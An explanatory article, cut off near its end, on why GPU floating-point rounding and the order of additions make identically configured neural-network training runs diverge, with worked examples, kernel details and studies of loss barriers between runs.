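# GPU floating-point nondeterminism in neural network training: why identical configurations reach different solutions

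## Floating-point addition, seeds and what "the same training run" means

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes, until its outputs fit a set of examples. Researchers do most of this work on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform thousands of arithmetic operations in parallel. A training run's configuration consists of the code, the data, the architecture, the optimizer settings and the seed that starts the random number generator. Two runs with the same configuration, on the same machine with the same software, can still end with different weights.

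*Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect in a graph neural network, which processes items joined by links. The network trains in under a second and sorts 2,708 scientific papers into seven classes. Every run had identical inputs, and the only operation whose result could vary was `index_add`, a PyTorch function that adds values into chosen positions of an array. After ten passes through the data, 1,000 runs had produced 1,000 different sets of weights, all with similar loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The variation disappeared with a deterministic version of `index_add`, used both in training and in running the finished model.

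When only the training was nondeterministic, the outputs varied by only about four parts in a million on average. The experiment therefore shows that the runs differed, but not that they reached solutions different enough for a user to notice. Whether differences this small grow depends on the training process.

### A training run and its seed

A run begins with initial weights, usually random ones. The program takes a batch of examples, passes them through the network and computes the loss. It then computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes, and moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent, one update is

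θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ

where θₜ is the list of all weights at step t, gₜ is the gradient on the current batch and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The program repeats this thousands or millions of times. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, write the whole run as one map applied over and over to the initial weights, θₜ₊₁ = T(θₜ; ξₜ). The symbol ξₜ stands for everything that chance can affect in step t: the choice of batch, random alterations of the examples, and nondeterminism in the hardware. Because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, a change to a single weight enters the input of every later step.

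Most of the randomness in ξ is deliberate. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) lists as sources the initial weights, the shuffling of the data, data augmentation (random changes to the training examples) and random operations inside the network such as dropout, which temporarily disables some of its units. *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) describes how some image generators also add fresh random noise to the loss at every step. A pseudo-random generator computes all these random values from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed yields the same sequence on the same system.

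Fixing the seeds is sometimes enough to make training reproducible. Jordan, in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), used separate seeds for initialization, data order and augmentation. With all three fixed, repeated runs produced the same network every time. Whether same-seed runs diverge depends on which operations the program uses and how the software implements them.

A seed may also fix less than the experimenter intends. A PyTorch program can draw random numbers from PyTorch's own generator, from Python's, from NumPy's and from the worker processes that load data, and PyTorch's *Reproducibility* documentation page (2026) gives separate seeding instructions for them. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, reports that its seed controlled initialization and dropout but not data shuffling, so runs with three different seeds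 saw the same batches in the same order. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), the seed covers initialization and data order in one experiment but only initialization in the others. Anyone who compares the spread between seeds across papers needs to check what each seed controlled.

No seed controls the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Summers and Dinneen note that users can turn nondeterministic behavior on or off in cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network operations, but cannot seed it.

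### Rounding and the order of addition

The order of additions matters because computers round each sum. A floating-point number has the form ±m × 2ᵏ, where m is a whole number of at most t binary digits and k sets the scale. The common 32-bit format, float32, has t = 24. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which Google proposed for neural networks, has t = 8. The gap between neighboring representable numbers doubles at each power of two.

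The exact sum of two floating-point numbers often falls into one of these gaps, and the hardware then returns a nearby number that the format can hold. Higham's textbook chapter *Floating Point Arithmetic* (2002) gives the standard model of this error:

fl(a + b) = (a + b)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u

Here fl(a + b) is the computed sum, δ is the relative error and u is the unit roundoff, the largest relative error from one rounding. The value of u is 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006) in float32 and 2⁻⁸ (about 0.004) in bfloat16. When the exact sum lies midway between two neighbors, the usual rule is to round to the one whose m is even.

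Take 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216, and add 1 to it twice in float32. At this size neighboring numbers are 2 apart, so 2²⁴ + 1 lies midway between 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2. The tie rule selects 2²⁴, and the added 1 is lost. The second addition repeats the first, and the result is again 2²⁴. Adding the two ones to each other first gives 2 exactly, and the format can hold 2²⁴ + 2. So in float32

(2²⁴ + 1) + 1 = 2²⁴, but 2²⁴ + (1 + 1) = 2²⁴ + 2.

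In bfloat16 the same thing happens at 256. If the hardware rounds every sum to bfloat16, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Floating-point addition is not associative, so grouping the terms differently can change the result, although swapping the two numbers within a single addition does not.

The numbers don't have to be large, because the effect depends on their ratio. Warden, an engineer who worked on Google's TensorFlow library, gives an example in *Why is it so difficult to retrain neural networks*. In float32, adding 0.00000005 to 1.0 twice gives 1, but adding the two small numbers together first and then adding their sum to 1.0 gives 1.00000012.

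Such losses can happen many times in a long sum. Higham's online article *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?* uses the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit in exact arithmetic. In bfloat16 the total stops at 5.0625 after 65 terms, because bfloat16 numbers between 4 and 8 are 1/32 apart and a term smaller than 1/64 no longer changes the total. In float32 the sum keeps growing for about two million terms. The bfloat16 example is a severe case, since real programs often avoid the worst of these losses by storing values in bfloat16 and adding them in float32.

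Higher precision shrinks the effect but doesn't remove it. Shanmugavelu and colleagues summed lists of random numbers in 64-bit arithmetic, then shuffled each list and summed it again. The two totals differed by around 10⁻¹⁵ for a hundred numbers and by a few times 10⁻¹³ for a million. Training involves such sums at every step. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out that they occur inside every matrix multiplication, in the normalization of a network's internal values, and in the computation of the loss and the gradient. An operation that combines many numbers into one, such as a sum, is called a reduction.

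This rounding is deterministic. The IEEE 754 standard, which virtually all modern processors implement, requires each basic operation to return the exact result rounded by a fixed rule, so the same additions in the same order, under the same rule, always give the same bits. Shanmugavelu and colleagues tested this on an ordinary processor by dividing a sum among several threads, the parallel strands of a program. They got five different totals in ten trials without an enforced order, and the same total in all ten trials with one.

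The same holds for an entire training run. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with 11,856 weights once with 4 processor threads and once with 16. For a model this small, the software arranged the sums the same way both times, and every final weight matched to the last bit. So when reruns with the same seed diverge through rounding, something has changed the sequence of operations. On a GPU, a common cause is atomic addition, an instruction that lets many threads add to one memory cell in whatever order they arrive.

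### Three comparisons that share a name

Researchers describe several different experiments as repeating a training run. They differ in what the experimenter holds fixed.

| Comparison | What stays fixed | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same-seed rerun | The configuration, the kind of hardware and the software | The order of operations, where the software leaves it open |
| Changed numerical environment | The configuration | The hardware, libraries, thread count or choice of GPU routines |
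| Changed seed | Everything except the seed | Initial weights, data order and other deliberate random draws |

Run-to-run nondeterminism means that the same program, with the same input and numerical environment, produces different output bits. Only a rerun with the same seed measures it. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), Bhojanapalli and colleagues removed all deliberate randomness from training and then measured churn, the share of test examples on which two models predict different labels. Churn fell to zero on CPUs but not on GPUs and similar accelerators, and they attribute the remaining churn to the hardware.

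Changing the numerical environment can change the result of training even when each environment gives repeatable results. Donaghy and colleagues reserve "determinism" for repeatability on one machine in one environment, and "reproducibility" for bitwise identical results across different hardware. The order of additions is only one obstacle to reproducibility. Some hardware computes a × b + c in a single instruction that rounds once, while other hardware multiplies and then adds, rounding twice. Apple's GPUs replace the smallest numbers with zero, whereas NVIDIA's GPUs keep them by default. PyTorch therefore does not guarantee identical results across its releases, across platforms, or between CPU and GPU, even with identical seeds.

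Changing the hardware can also change the random draws. Donaghy and colleagues note that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU generate three different random sequences from the same seed. Two runs with the same seed on different hardware may therefore start from different weights and process the data in a different order. Ootani avoided this by giving both runs in each pair the same initial weights, data split and batch order, so that only the arithmetic differed. Going from one thread to four still changed which runs learned to generalize.

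These comparisons can give very different results, even on the same model. Dufour and colleagues trained an image generator and scored it by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. Across 25 runs with different seeds, the score had a mean of 34.7 and a standard deviation of 0.44. Across 24 reruns with the same seed, the standard deviation was 0.047, less than the variation from drawing new images from one fixed network. Using the seed experiment to estimate rerun variation in the score would therefore have overstated it about ninefold. Yet the weights of the same-seed reruns differed by 5 to 6% of their overall size, and by 33% in one case.

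That ratio does not carry over to other settings. Ootani reports that Summers and Dinneen found about as much variation when only low-level nondeterminism remained as when they changed the seed. An experiment on one comparison is therefore only indirect evidence about another, and the strength of that evidence depends on the model, the task and the quantity measured.

### When different weights mean a different solution

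Two networks can have different weights and still compute the same function. For example, reordering the units in a layer, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the outputs. Researchers therefore look at properties other than the weights to decide whether two runs reached different solutions.

One of these is the basin a network ends up in. Kwok and colleagues define a basin as a low-loss region of weight space whose points are linearly connected, meaning that loss stays low along the straight line between any two networks in it. Averaging the weights of two networks in the same basin therefore gives another network that works. Two networks share a basin if their loss barrier, the largest rise in loss along the line between them, is near zero.

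Interpretability researchers, who study how networks compute their outputs, look instead for circuits. A circuit is a set of network components that researchers claim carries out a particular computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines it more formally as part of a graph of the model's computation, in which the nodes are components or internal features and the edges are the flow of information between them. Two networks can give the same answer to every input but have different circuits. For example, networks trained on modular addition can use different frequency sets, the few Fourier frequencies from which they construct their answers.

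Sometimes the difference is visible in accuracy alone. Grokking is generalization that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Grokking* for small networks that learn tables of arithmetic operations. In their best-known example, a network learned division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around at 97, from half of all possible equations. It fitted those almost perfectly within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy on the remaining equations improved very little before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to reach the same level. During that interval, training accuracy alone does not indicate whether the network will generalize.

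## Where the order of additions changes on a GPU

A GPU adds a long list of numbers by dividing it among many threads and then combining their partial sums. The GPU function that does this is called a kernel. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* that a kernel's threads are grouped into blocks of at most 1,024, and that each block runs from start to finish on one of the GPU's cores. On NVIDIA hardware, each block is divided into warps, which are groups of 32 threads that receive their instructions together.

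NVIDIA, in *Controlling Floating-Point Determinism in NVIDIA CCCL*, sets out how its standard summation routine uses this structure:

1. Each thread adds the numbers assigned to it.
2. The threads in a warp pass their results to one another and add them.
3. The warps in a block combine their results through memory that the whole block shares, which leaves one partial sum per block.
4. A second kernel adds the partial sums from all the blocks.

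The program fixes in advance which numbers are added together. A slow thread can delay an addition, but it can't change which two numbers go into it. The additions form a tree, with the original numbers at the leaves and the total at the root. In the version that Shanmugavelu and colleagues use within a block, adding eight numbers takes three rounds. The first round adds number 1 to number 5, 2 to 6, 3 to 7 and 4 to 8. The second adds those four results in pairs, and the third adds the remaining two to get the total. Every run rounds the same intermediate results in the same way, so the total is the same to the last bit.

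With atomic addition, each block instead adds its partial sum to a single memory cell as soon as the sum is ready. The hardware guarantees that every partial sum is added, but not in what order. If three blocks hold the float32 partial sums 1, 1 and 16,777,216, rounding makes the total 16,777,216 when the large one is added first and 16,777,218 when it is added last.

Programmers use atomic addition because blocks on different cores have no built-in point at which they all wait for one another. Starting a second kernel creates such a point. Alternatively, each block can add one to a shared counter when it finishes. The count identifies the last block, which then adds all the partial sums in a fixed order. The counter is also atomic, but it counts in whole numbers, which give the same total in any order. Atomic instructions therefore cause variation only when they combine rounded numbers.

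The resulting variation is not always normally distributed. Shanmugavelu and colleagues took 100 lists of a million numbers and summed each list 10,000 times, using a tree within blocks and atomic addition between them. The differences from a fixed-order sum approached a normal distribution. When they used atomic addition for every number, the distribution was not normal. They could not explain its shape because NVIDIA does not publish the details of how its GPUs schedule work.

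NVIDIA's routine uses the fixed tree by default, but users can choose atomic addition instead for speed. The default guarantees identical bits only for the same input and kernel settings on the same GPU. A third mode gives the same bits on different GPUs by first grouping the numbers by magnitude into fixed ranges.

### Parallelism alone does not change the order

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test that multiplies the same two 2,048 × 2,048 bfloat16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU. Every result is bitwise identical to the first. This is a simple counterexample to a common account of GPU nondeterminism, which holds that results vary because threads finish in an unpredictable order and floating-point addition depends on order.

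Each entry in a matrix product is a sum, so the multiplication contains millions of reductions. The software divides the output into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to one core, which performs all the additions for that tile. The cores work in parallel, but no two add to the same entry, so their relative speed does not affect the result.

This arrangement needs enough tiles to keep the GPU busy. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 entries, cut into tiles of 128 by 128, occupies only 64 cores. A library may then divide each sum among several cores, a method known as split-K. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *DASH* that matrix multiplication can become nondeterministic only when the software splits the sums in this way. A split sum is still repeatable if the software adds the cores' contributions in a fixed order.

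NVIDIA guaranteed that a given version of its matrix library, cuBLAS, would return the same bits at every run on GPUs with the same architecture and number of cores. A user quotes this guarantee, which does not hold across versions, in *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, a thread on the company's developer forum. For a related library, NVIDIA warns that the bits may also change with the GPU architecture, the number of threads or the layout of the matrices in memory. A matrix multiplication can therefore give the same result in every same-seed rerun but a different one after a software update.

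The variation can also occur on CPUs. In a talk titled *Determinism in Deep Learning*, NVIDIA engineer Riach (2019) described training a small TensorFlow model five times on a CPU and five times on a GPU, without any measures to fix the order of operations. The final loss ranged from 6.17 to 6.34 on the CPU, while the five GPU losses agreed to within a ten-millionth. Riach traced the CPU variation to the weight-update step and removed it by restricting the program to one thread.

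### Batch size and language-model inference

The common account fits least well for the answers of language models, where people most often notice the problem. The same question can produce different answers even when a user sets the model always to choose its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). Thinking Machines attributes this mainly to batch size, the number of users' requests that a server processes together, which depends on how busy the server is.

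In exact arithmetic, the other requests in a batch would not affect a request's result, because each row of a matrix product depends only on its own row of input. But the software selects a kernel to suit the shape of the whole batch. When there are many rows, each core can compute complete sums, but when there are few, the software may split each sum among cores to avoid leaving some idle. Splitting the sums changes the order of additions for every request in the batch.

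A second test in the article isolates this effect by multiplying one row of 4,096 numbers by a large matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. Every entry in the row's result is a sum of 4,096 products that can each reach a million in size, and the two versions differ by up to 1,669. Rerunning the script gives exactly the same discrepancy, so each calculation is repeatable and the result changes only because the batch size does. On a server, the batch size depends on the load, which users can't see, so the change looks random to them.

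In *God Does Not Play Dice*, Bao, Wang and Chen (2026) examined GPU kernels written by AI agents and found the same dependence on batch size in 19 of the 83 kernels for which batch size was relevant. One attention kernel split a sum into a number of pieces calculated directly from the batch size. Bao and colleagues agree with Thinking Machines that unordered atomic additions are uncommon when modern language models generate output.

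### What the backward pass adds

Training differs from inference in two ways that have opposite effects on reproducibility. The experimenter fixes the batch shapes, so a rerun with the same seed uses the same shapes at every step, and dependence on batch size cannot cause variation between the runs. Qiang and colleagues also draw this contrast with inference. But training includes a backward pass, which computes the gradients after the forward pass has computed the outputs, and the backward pass adds sums that inference does not have.

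These sums arise wherever the forward pass uses one number in several places. A language model, for example, stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. If a token appears 500 times in a batch, the forward pass only reads its embedding 500 times, but the backward pass has to add 500 contributions to that embedding's gradient. If different threads compute those contributions, atomic addition is a convenient way to sum them.

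Changing the shapes, the library or the hardware can alter the order of additions in any reduction. Fewer operations can vary in a same-seed rerun:

| Operation | Can a same-seed rerun differ? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matrix multiplication, normalization, forward pass of attention | Normally no | One block usually completes each sum |
| Scatter and index additions | Yes | Several threads add to the same position |
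| Gradients of convolution, pooling and embeddings | Yes, with some algorithms | Many uses of one number contribute to its gradient |
| Backward pass of attention | Yes, by default in the fast versions | Several cores contribute to each query's gradient |
| Automatic choice of the fastest algorithm | Yes | Timings vary from run to run |
| Sums across several GPUs | Yes, in some setups | The grouping of gradients can depend on when they are ready |

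When scatter and index additions, such as `index_add`, add several values to the same position, the order in which the values arrive can affect the result. PyTorch's *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms* page lists these functions among a few dozen operations that are normally nondeterministic. The list also includes the gradients of `gather` and `index_select`, two functions that read values from chosen positions. These gradients are nondeterministic for the same reason as the embedding gradient.

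An operation on PyTorch's list may still give identical results every time a given program runs. Shanmugavelu and colleagues tested the operations that PyTorch listed in 2024, using 10,000 runs on an NVIDIA H100 GPU, and saw only nine vary. `index_add` had the largest average relative difference, about five parts in a million. Six of the nine did not vary under some settings. Larger inputs varied more because the order of additions had more chances to change. A short test on small arrays can therefore miss nondeterminism that appears in a full training run.

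#### Convolution, pooling and embeddings

A convolution applies the same small set of weights, a filter, at every position in an image, so the gradient of each weight is a sum over all positions and all images in the batch. Riach found atomic additions in this sum and in the sum for the gradient of the bias, a constant that the layer adds to its outputs.

Riach also found them in max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window of an image. When windows overlap, one value can be the maximum in several of them. In the example from his talk, it is the maximum in four, so its gradient is the sum of four contributions. cuDNN already had deterministic algorithms for convolution and pooling, and Riach added a setting to TensorFlow that selected them.

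A software upgrade can make a program's reruns differ when they previously matched exactly, even if the user's code hasn't changed, because the set of nondeterministic operations can vary between versions. In *Embedding became non-deterministic in PyTorch 2.11*, a thread on PyTorch's discussion forum, a user reports that some models stopped giving repeatable results after an upgrade from version 2.8 to 2.12. The user traced the change to a new kernel for embedding gradients, which PyTorch uses only for certain shapes. A PyTorch developer replied that the project guarantees deterministic behavior only when the user requests it. PyTorch's list of nondeterministic operations now includes the ordinary embedding operation, which an earlier edition did not mention.

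#### Attention

A language model uses attention to combine information from different tokens. Each token has a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. The model compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens and uses the results to weight those tokens' values. In the backward pass, the gradient of a key or a value is a sum over queries, and the gradient of a query is a sum over keys.

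FlashAttention, a widely used implementation of attention, divides the keys and values among the GPU's cores. As Qiang and colleagues explain, each core can then compute the gradients of its own keys and values independently. But the contributions to each query's gradient are spread across many cores, which by default combine them by atomic addition, in an order that can vary. The forward pass usually avoids this problem by completing each sum within one block.

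Qiang and colleagues repeated an identical backward pass ten times, recorded the largest deviation of any gradient entry from a reference result each time, and averaged the ten values. The average was 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ when every token could use every other token, and 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ with the causal restriction common in language models, which limits each token to itself and earlier tokens. With a fixed order of accumulation, the deviation was exactly zero. These are absolute differences in the worst entry, so their importance depends on the size of the gradients. They also come from single backward passes on random inputs, and do not show how far apart two complete training runs would end.

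How exposed a model is to this nondeterminism depends on which attention implementation it uses. PyTorch offers four on NVIDIA GPUs and may choose among them at run time. All four have a deterministic forward pass, but three, including FlashAttention, have a nondeterministic backward pass by default. The fourth builds attention from standard operations such as matrix multiplication, and PyTorch lists it as deterministic when the user turns on the general deterministic setting. The four also add in different orders, so switching between them can change the bits of the result even when each one is deterministic.

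### Automatic selection and sums across GPUs

A program's results can vary between runs even if every kernel it might use is deterministic. Many libraries offer several algorithms for the same operation, time them at the start of a run and keep the fastest. When two algorithms are almost equally fast, small fluctuations in timing can change which one is chosen. According to PyTorch's documentation, two runs on the same machine may select different convolution algorithms when cuDNN's optional benchmarking feature is on. The program then uses the chosen algorithm for the rest of the run, so two runs with the same seed may add numbers in different orders throughout, even though neither contains a race between threads.

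Compilers that generate GPU code make similar choices. PyTorch's compiler, Inductor, normally times alternative configurations for matrix multiplication, convolution, attention and other reductions. Yang and colleagues explain that changing the number of threads, the number of values each thread holds or the number of warps changes the tree of additions. Loading data further in advance does not, because the values still enter the sum in the same order.

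Large training runs add a further reduction, because each GPU typically computes a gradient from part of the batch and the GPUs then add their gradients together. Riach tested this with Horovod, a library for training on several GPUs, after making the work on each single GPU deterministic. Two GPUs gave repeatable results immediately, but more than two did not. Each total needs only one addition with two GPUs, but with more GPUs the additions can be grouped in different ways. Horovod combined gradients into larger packages as they became ready, and Riach tentatively concluded that this changed the order of additions from step to step. His remedy was to turn the feature off.

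That finding concerns software from 2019 and does not apply to every multi-GPU system. NVIDIA's more recent hardware can add the gradients inside the network switch that connects the GPUs. Thinking Machines notes that these sums are deterministic on the Blackwell generation, and on the older Hopper generation with version 12.8 or later of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. Changing the number of GPUs can still alter the sum, even where reruns on a fixed number match exactly.

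Some differences between reruns don't come from reordered additions. Riach also found one that appeared only every few thousand steps, at no consistent place in the network. It did not occur on a computing cluster, and it stopped on his own machine when he updated the GPU driver. He listed memory errors and incorrect handling of cached data among the possible causes but did not identify the actual cause. He built a tool to locate such faults by recording intermediate results in two runs and reporting the first step and operation at which they differ.

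### A thousand different networks and one identical pair

The outcome depends heavily on which operations the program uses. In a severe case, Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained a graph network 1,000 times from identical starts and got 1,000 different sets of weights. Each item in such a network repeatedly collects information from the items linked to it, so the design relies on `index_add`, the only nondeterministic operation in the program.

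Inference with the trained networks used the same operation as training. When both training and inference were nondeterministic, about 21% of the output values differed from those of the fully deterministic version. The share was 16% when only training was nondeterministic and 12% when only inference was. A comparison of two such networks that uses a nondeterministic forward pass therefore includes some variation that training did not cause.

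*Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (Thomas, 2026) reports the opposite result. Thomas trained a model with 163 million weights, similar in design to OpenAI's GPT-2, on a rented machine with eight 40 GB NVIDIA A100 GPUs. Training on about 3.26 billion tokens took just under three and a half hours. More than a month later, he ran the same code on another rented machine of the same type. Both models had a loss of 3.691526 on his test set, and their weight files were identical bit for bit.

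Thomas had set the seed to 42 for Python, PyTorch and the GPUs, but had not turned on any deterministic settings. Dropout disabled a random 10% of the network's internal values in each forward pass, and the training used reduced-precision arithmetic for speed, which makes each rounding coarser. With seeds of 22 and 67, the test loss changed to 3.673 and 3.654. The two original runs matched because the seed reproduced every random draw and the software reproduced every sum, including those across eight GPUs.

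The match surprised Thomas because setting the seeds had not been enough to get repeatable results when he fine-tuned Qwen on an earlier project, and he had also needed PyTorch's deterministic settings. His GPT-2-style model contains both embeddings and attention, whose gradients can vary between runs, so the kernels for both must have given repeatable sums in his setup. The post does not give the PyTorch version or the attention implementation, which would best explain why. One matching pair shows that a complete language-model training run can be bitwise repeatable without special settings, but users with another PyTorch version or attention kernel would have to rerun their own program to check whether it is repeatable too.

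## How a rounding difference grows during training

When two runs round a single sum differently, their weights come out slightly different. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured how fast this gap widens in language models with a billion weights. Three runs started from bitwise identical weights, with the same seed, code and type of GPU. After one step, the distance between two runs was 2.5 millionths of the overall size of the weights. After 100 steps it was 1.9%, more than 7,000 times larger. In the training log, which gave the loss to only four digits, the runs first differed between step 7 and step 26, depending on the pair.

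### A linear approximation

Whether a small difference grows depends on the shape of the loss surface, which gives the loss for every possible setting of the weights. Take two copies of a network, one with weights θₜ and the other with weights θₜ + δₜ, where δₜ is tiny. Under gradient descent, each copy moves against its own gradient. If g(θ) is the gradient at θ, then

g(θₜ + δₜ) ≈ g(θₜ) + Hₜδₜ

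Here Hₜ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the surface curves around θₜ. Subtracting one copy's update from the other's gives

δₜ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηHₜ)δₜ

where I is the identity matrix and η is again the learning rate. In a direction where the surface has curvature λ (an eigenvalue of Hₜ), each step multiplies the difference by 1 − ηλ. With a learning rate of 0.1, some possible cases are:

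| Curvature λ | Factor per step | Size of the difference after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.001 times the original |
| 0 | 1 | Unchanged |
| −0.1 | 1.01 | 1.10 times the original |
| 25 | −1.5 | 58 times the original |

The difference shrinks where the curvature is between 0 and 2/η, which is 20 in this example. It grows where the curvature is negative, because the surface there is shaped like a ridge and the two copies slide away from each other. It also grows where the curvature exceeds 2/η, because the valley there is so steep that each step carries the weights past the bottom and farther up the other side.

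Even at 1% growth per step, a difference of 10⁻⁸ reaches 10⁻¹ after ln(10⁷)/ln(1.01) ≈ 1,620 steps, a small part of most training runs. The Lyapunov exponent Λ is the average logarithmic growth rate per step. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that a perturbation of size δ reaches size one after about log(1/δ)/Λ steps. Higher precision therefore delays the separation but does not prevent it, since at 1% growth a difference a thousand times smaller would need only about 690 more steps.

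The approximation holds only while the two copies are close together. The Hessian also changes during training, so the difference may grow along a direction at one step and shrink along it later. Kwok and colleagues use the formula to derive an upper bound on the distance between the copies, which rises exponentially with the number of steps. Experiments are needed to show whether the distance in real training comes near this bound.

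### Perturbing one of two identical copies

To measure sensitivity directly, Kwok and colleagues used a procedure that they call spawn-and-perturb:

1. Train a network up to step t.
2. Copy it and add a small perturbation to the copy's weights.
3. Train both networks to the end with the same batches, the same data augmentation and deterministic computation.
4. Compare the two finished networks.

As a check, the researchers ran the procedure without a perturbation, and the two networks were identical. Any difference in the main experiments therefore comes from the perturbation. They measured each perturbation's size relative to the network's initial weights. Some perturbations followed the gradient of a random batch, like an extra training step, while others pointed in random directions.

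They compared the finished networks by four measures. The first was the L² distance, which is the straight-line distance between the two lists of weights. The second was the loss barrier, and the third was the same barrier recalculated after reordering one network's neurons to match the other's. The fourth, angular CKA (centered kernel alignment), compares the internal values that the two networks produce for the same inputs. It is 0 when those representations match and π/2 when they are completely dissimilar.

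If the finished networks have weights θ and θ′, and ℓ is the loss on the training data, the loss barrier is the largest value, over all α between 0 and 1, of

ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′)

The first term is the loss of a network whose weights are a mixture of the two networks' weights. The other terms subtract the corresponding value on a straight line between the two networks' losses. If both networks had a loss of 0.13 and averaging their weights gave a network with a loss of 1.13, the barrier would be at least 1. Kwok and colleagues estimated the barrier from 11 evenly spaced values of α.

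Their main experiments trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, for 25,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. At the start of training, a perturbation of 0.01% of the size of the initial weights produced a large barrier. They then applied this relative change to fewer and fewer weights, and changing a single weight, about one in a million, was still enough. That perturbation was well below the noise that nondeterministic hardware introduces, so the result applies to rounding differences too.

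The sensitivity fell quickly. The same perturbations led to much smaller barriers when the researchers applied them at about step 125, 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only perturbations of around 10% of the initial weight size still produced a barrier. The learning rate was still rising at step 125, which by itself would make differences grow faster, so the early gain in stability must come from a change in the network, such as a change in the curvature around its weights.

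A single perturbation probably understates what happens in a nondeterministic rerun, where new rounding differences can enter at every step. In a related comparison, Kwok and colleagues gave the two copies different random batches and augmentation from step t onward. The resulting barriers were at least as high as those from one perturbation the size of a single step's noise.

### What a loss barrier shows

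Two networks separated by a positive barrier are in different basins, but they may still compute the same function, because reordering a layer's neurons changes the weights without changing the outputs. A layer of 64 neurons has about 10⁸⁹ possible orderings.

The problem appears even in a network with two hidden neurons. Suppose each neuron multiplies the input x by a weight and replaces negative results with zero, and the network adds the two outputs. The network computes the absolute value |x| with weights 1 and −1, and also with weights −1 and 1. Averaging these two networks gives weights 0 and 0, and the output is then 0 for every input. If the task is to compute |x|, both original networks are perfect, but there is a barrier between them because their average is wrong for every input except 0.

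Kwok and colleagues tested whether reordering explained the barriers by using an algorithm that searches for the ordering of one network's neurons that brings its weights closest to the other's. Reordering the neurons this way did not lower the barriers in the ResNet-20 experiments. The algorithm does not always find the best ordering, so a better one may exist. However, the same kind of algorithm can partly reduce the barriers between networks that start from different random weights, so its failure on networks with nearly identical starts makes reordering an unlikely explanation.

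Other measurements support the same conclusion. Angular CKA, which does not depend on the order of the neurons, was higher for pairs of networks with higher barriers. Averaging the outputs of the original and perturbed networks also improved accuracy on test images more when the two networks had less similar representations. Averaging two networks that compute the same function would not improve accuracy, so these pairs must have learned different functions. However, this pattern did not appear when the researchers fine-tuned a vision transformer, an image classifier based on attention, on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

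Two networks in the same basin, with no barrier between them, can still give different answers to individual examples. Kwok and colleagues found that the representations of such networks also differed somewhat.

### Architecture, warm-up and pretraining

Some training choices made the ResNet less sensitive. One was a longer warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises gradually. Extending warm-up from the standard 2% of training to 20% lowered the barriers. This is consistent with the linear approximation, in which a smaller learning rate slows growth in directions of negative curvature and raises the 2/η threshold.

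Switching to an eight-layer network with wider layers and a similar number of weights improved stability more than any other single change the researchers tried. Because they changed width and depth together, the experiment does not show which of the two mattered. Combining this network with the longer warm-up improved stability further, but perturbations at the start of training still produced barriers. Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, made training less stable. The paper's main text reports that larger batches improve stability and that weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero, reduces it, but its appendix reports the opposite for both.

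Networks that have already learned another task are usually much more stable. Kwok and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning began from a late checkpoint, perturbations of up to 1% of the initial weight size, even at the first step, left barriers of 0.00 to two decimal places. When the order of the datasets was reversed, the barriers were at most 0.01. The pairs of networks still ended far apart in weight space, with L² distances of about 40 for one order and 60 to 70 for the other, so networks can have very different weights and still be in the same basin.

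More pretraining did not always make language models more stable. The researchers fine-tuned checkpoints of BERT, an early transformer language model, on five language tasks. On two of them, the checkpoint from 2 million steps of pretraining had larger barriers than those from 20,000 and 200,000 steps. OLMo-1B, a more recent model with about a billion weights, also became less stable with longer pretraining when fine-tuned on math problems. The researchers suggest that a model may fit its pretraining data so closely that it becomes brittle, but they did not test this. In the BERT experiments, the distance between weights also predicted the barrier poorly, although the two were closely related in the ResNets.

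### Why the growth is not exponential

Kwok and colleagues measured the distance and the barrier throughout ResNet training, and neither grew exponentially. Perturbations of very different sizes also gave almost the same curves. When they fine-tuned the CIFAR-100 network, increasing the perturbation a thousandfold, from 0.001% to 1%, raised the final distance only from 39.4 to 40.4. Under the linear approximation, the distance should also have increased a thousandfold.

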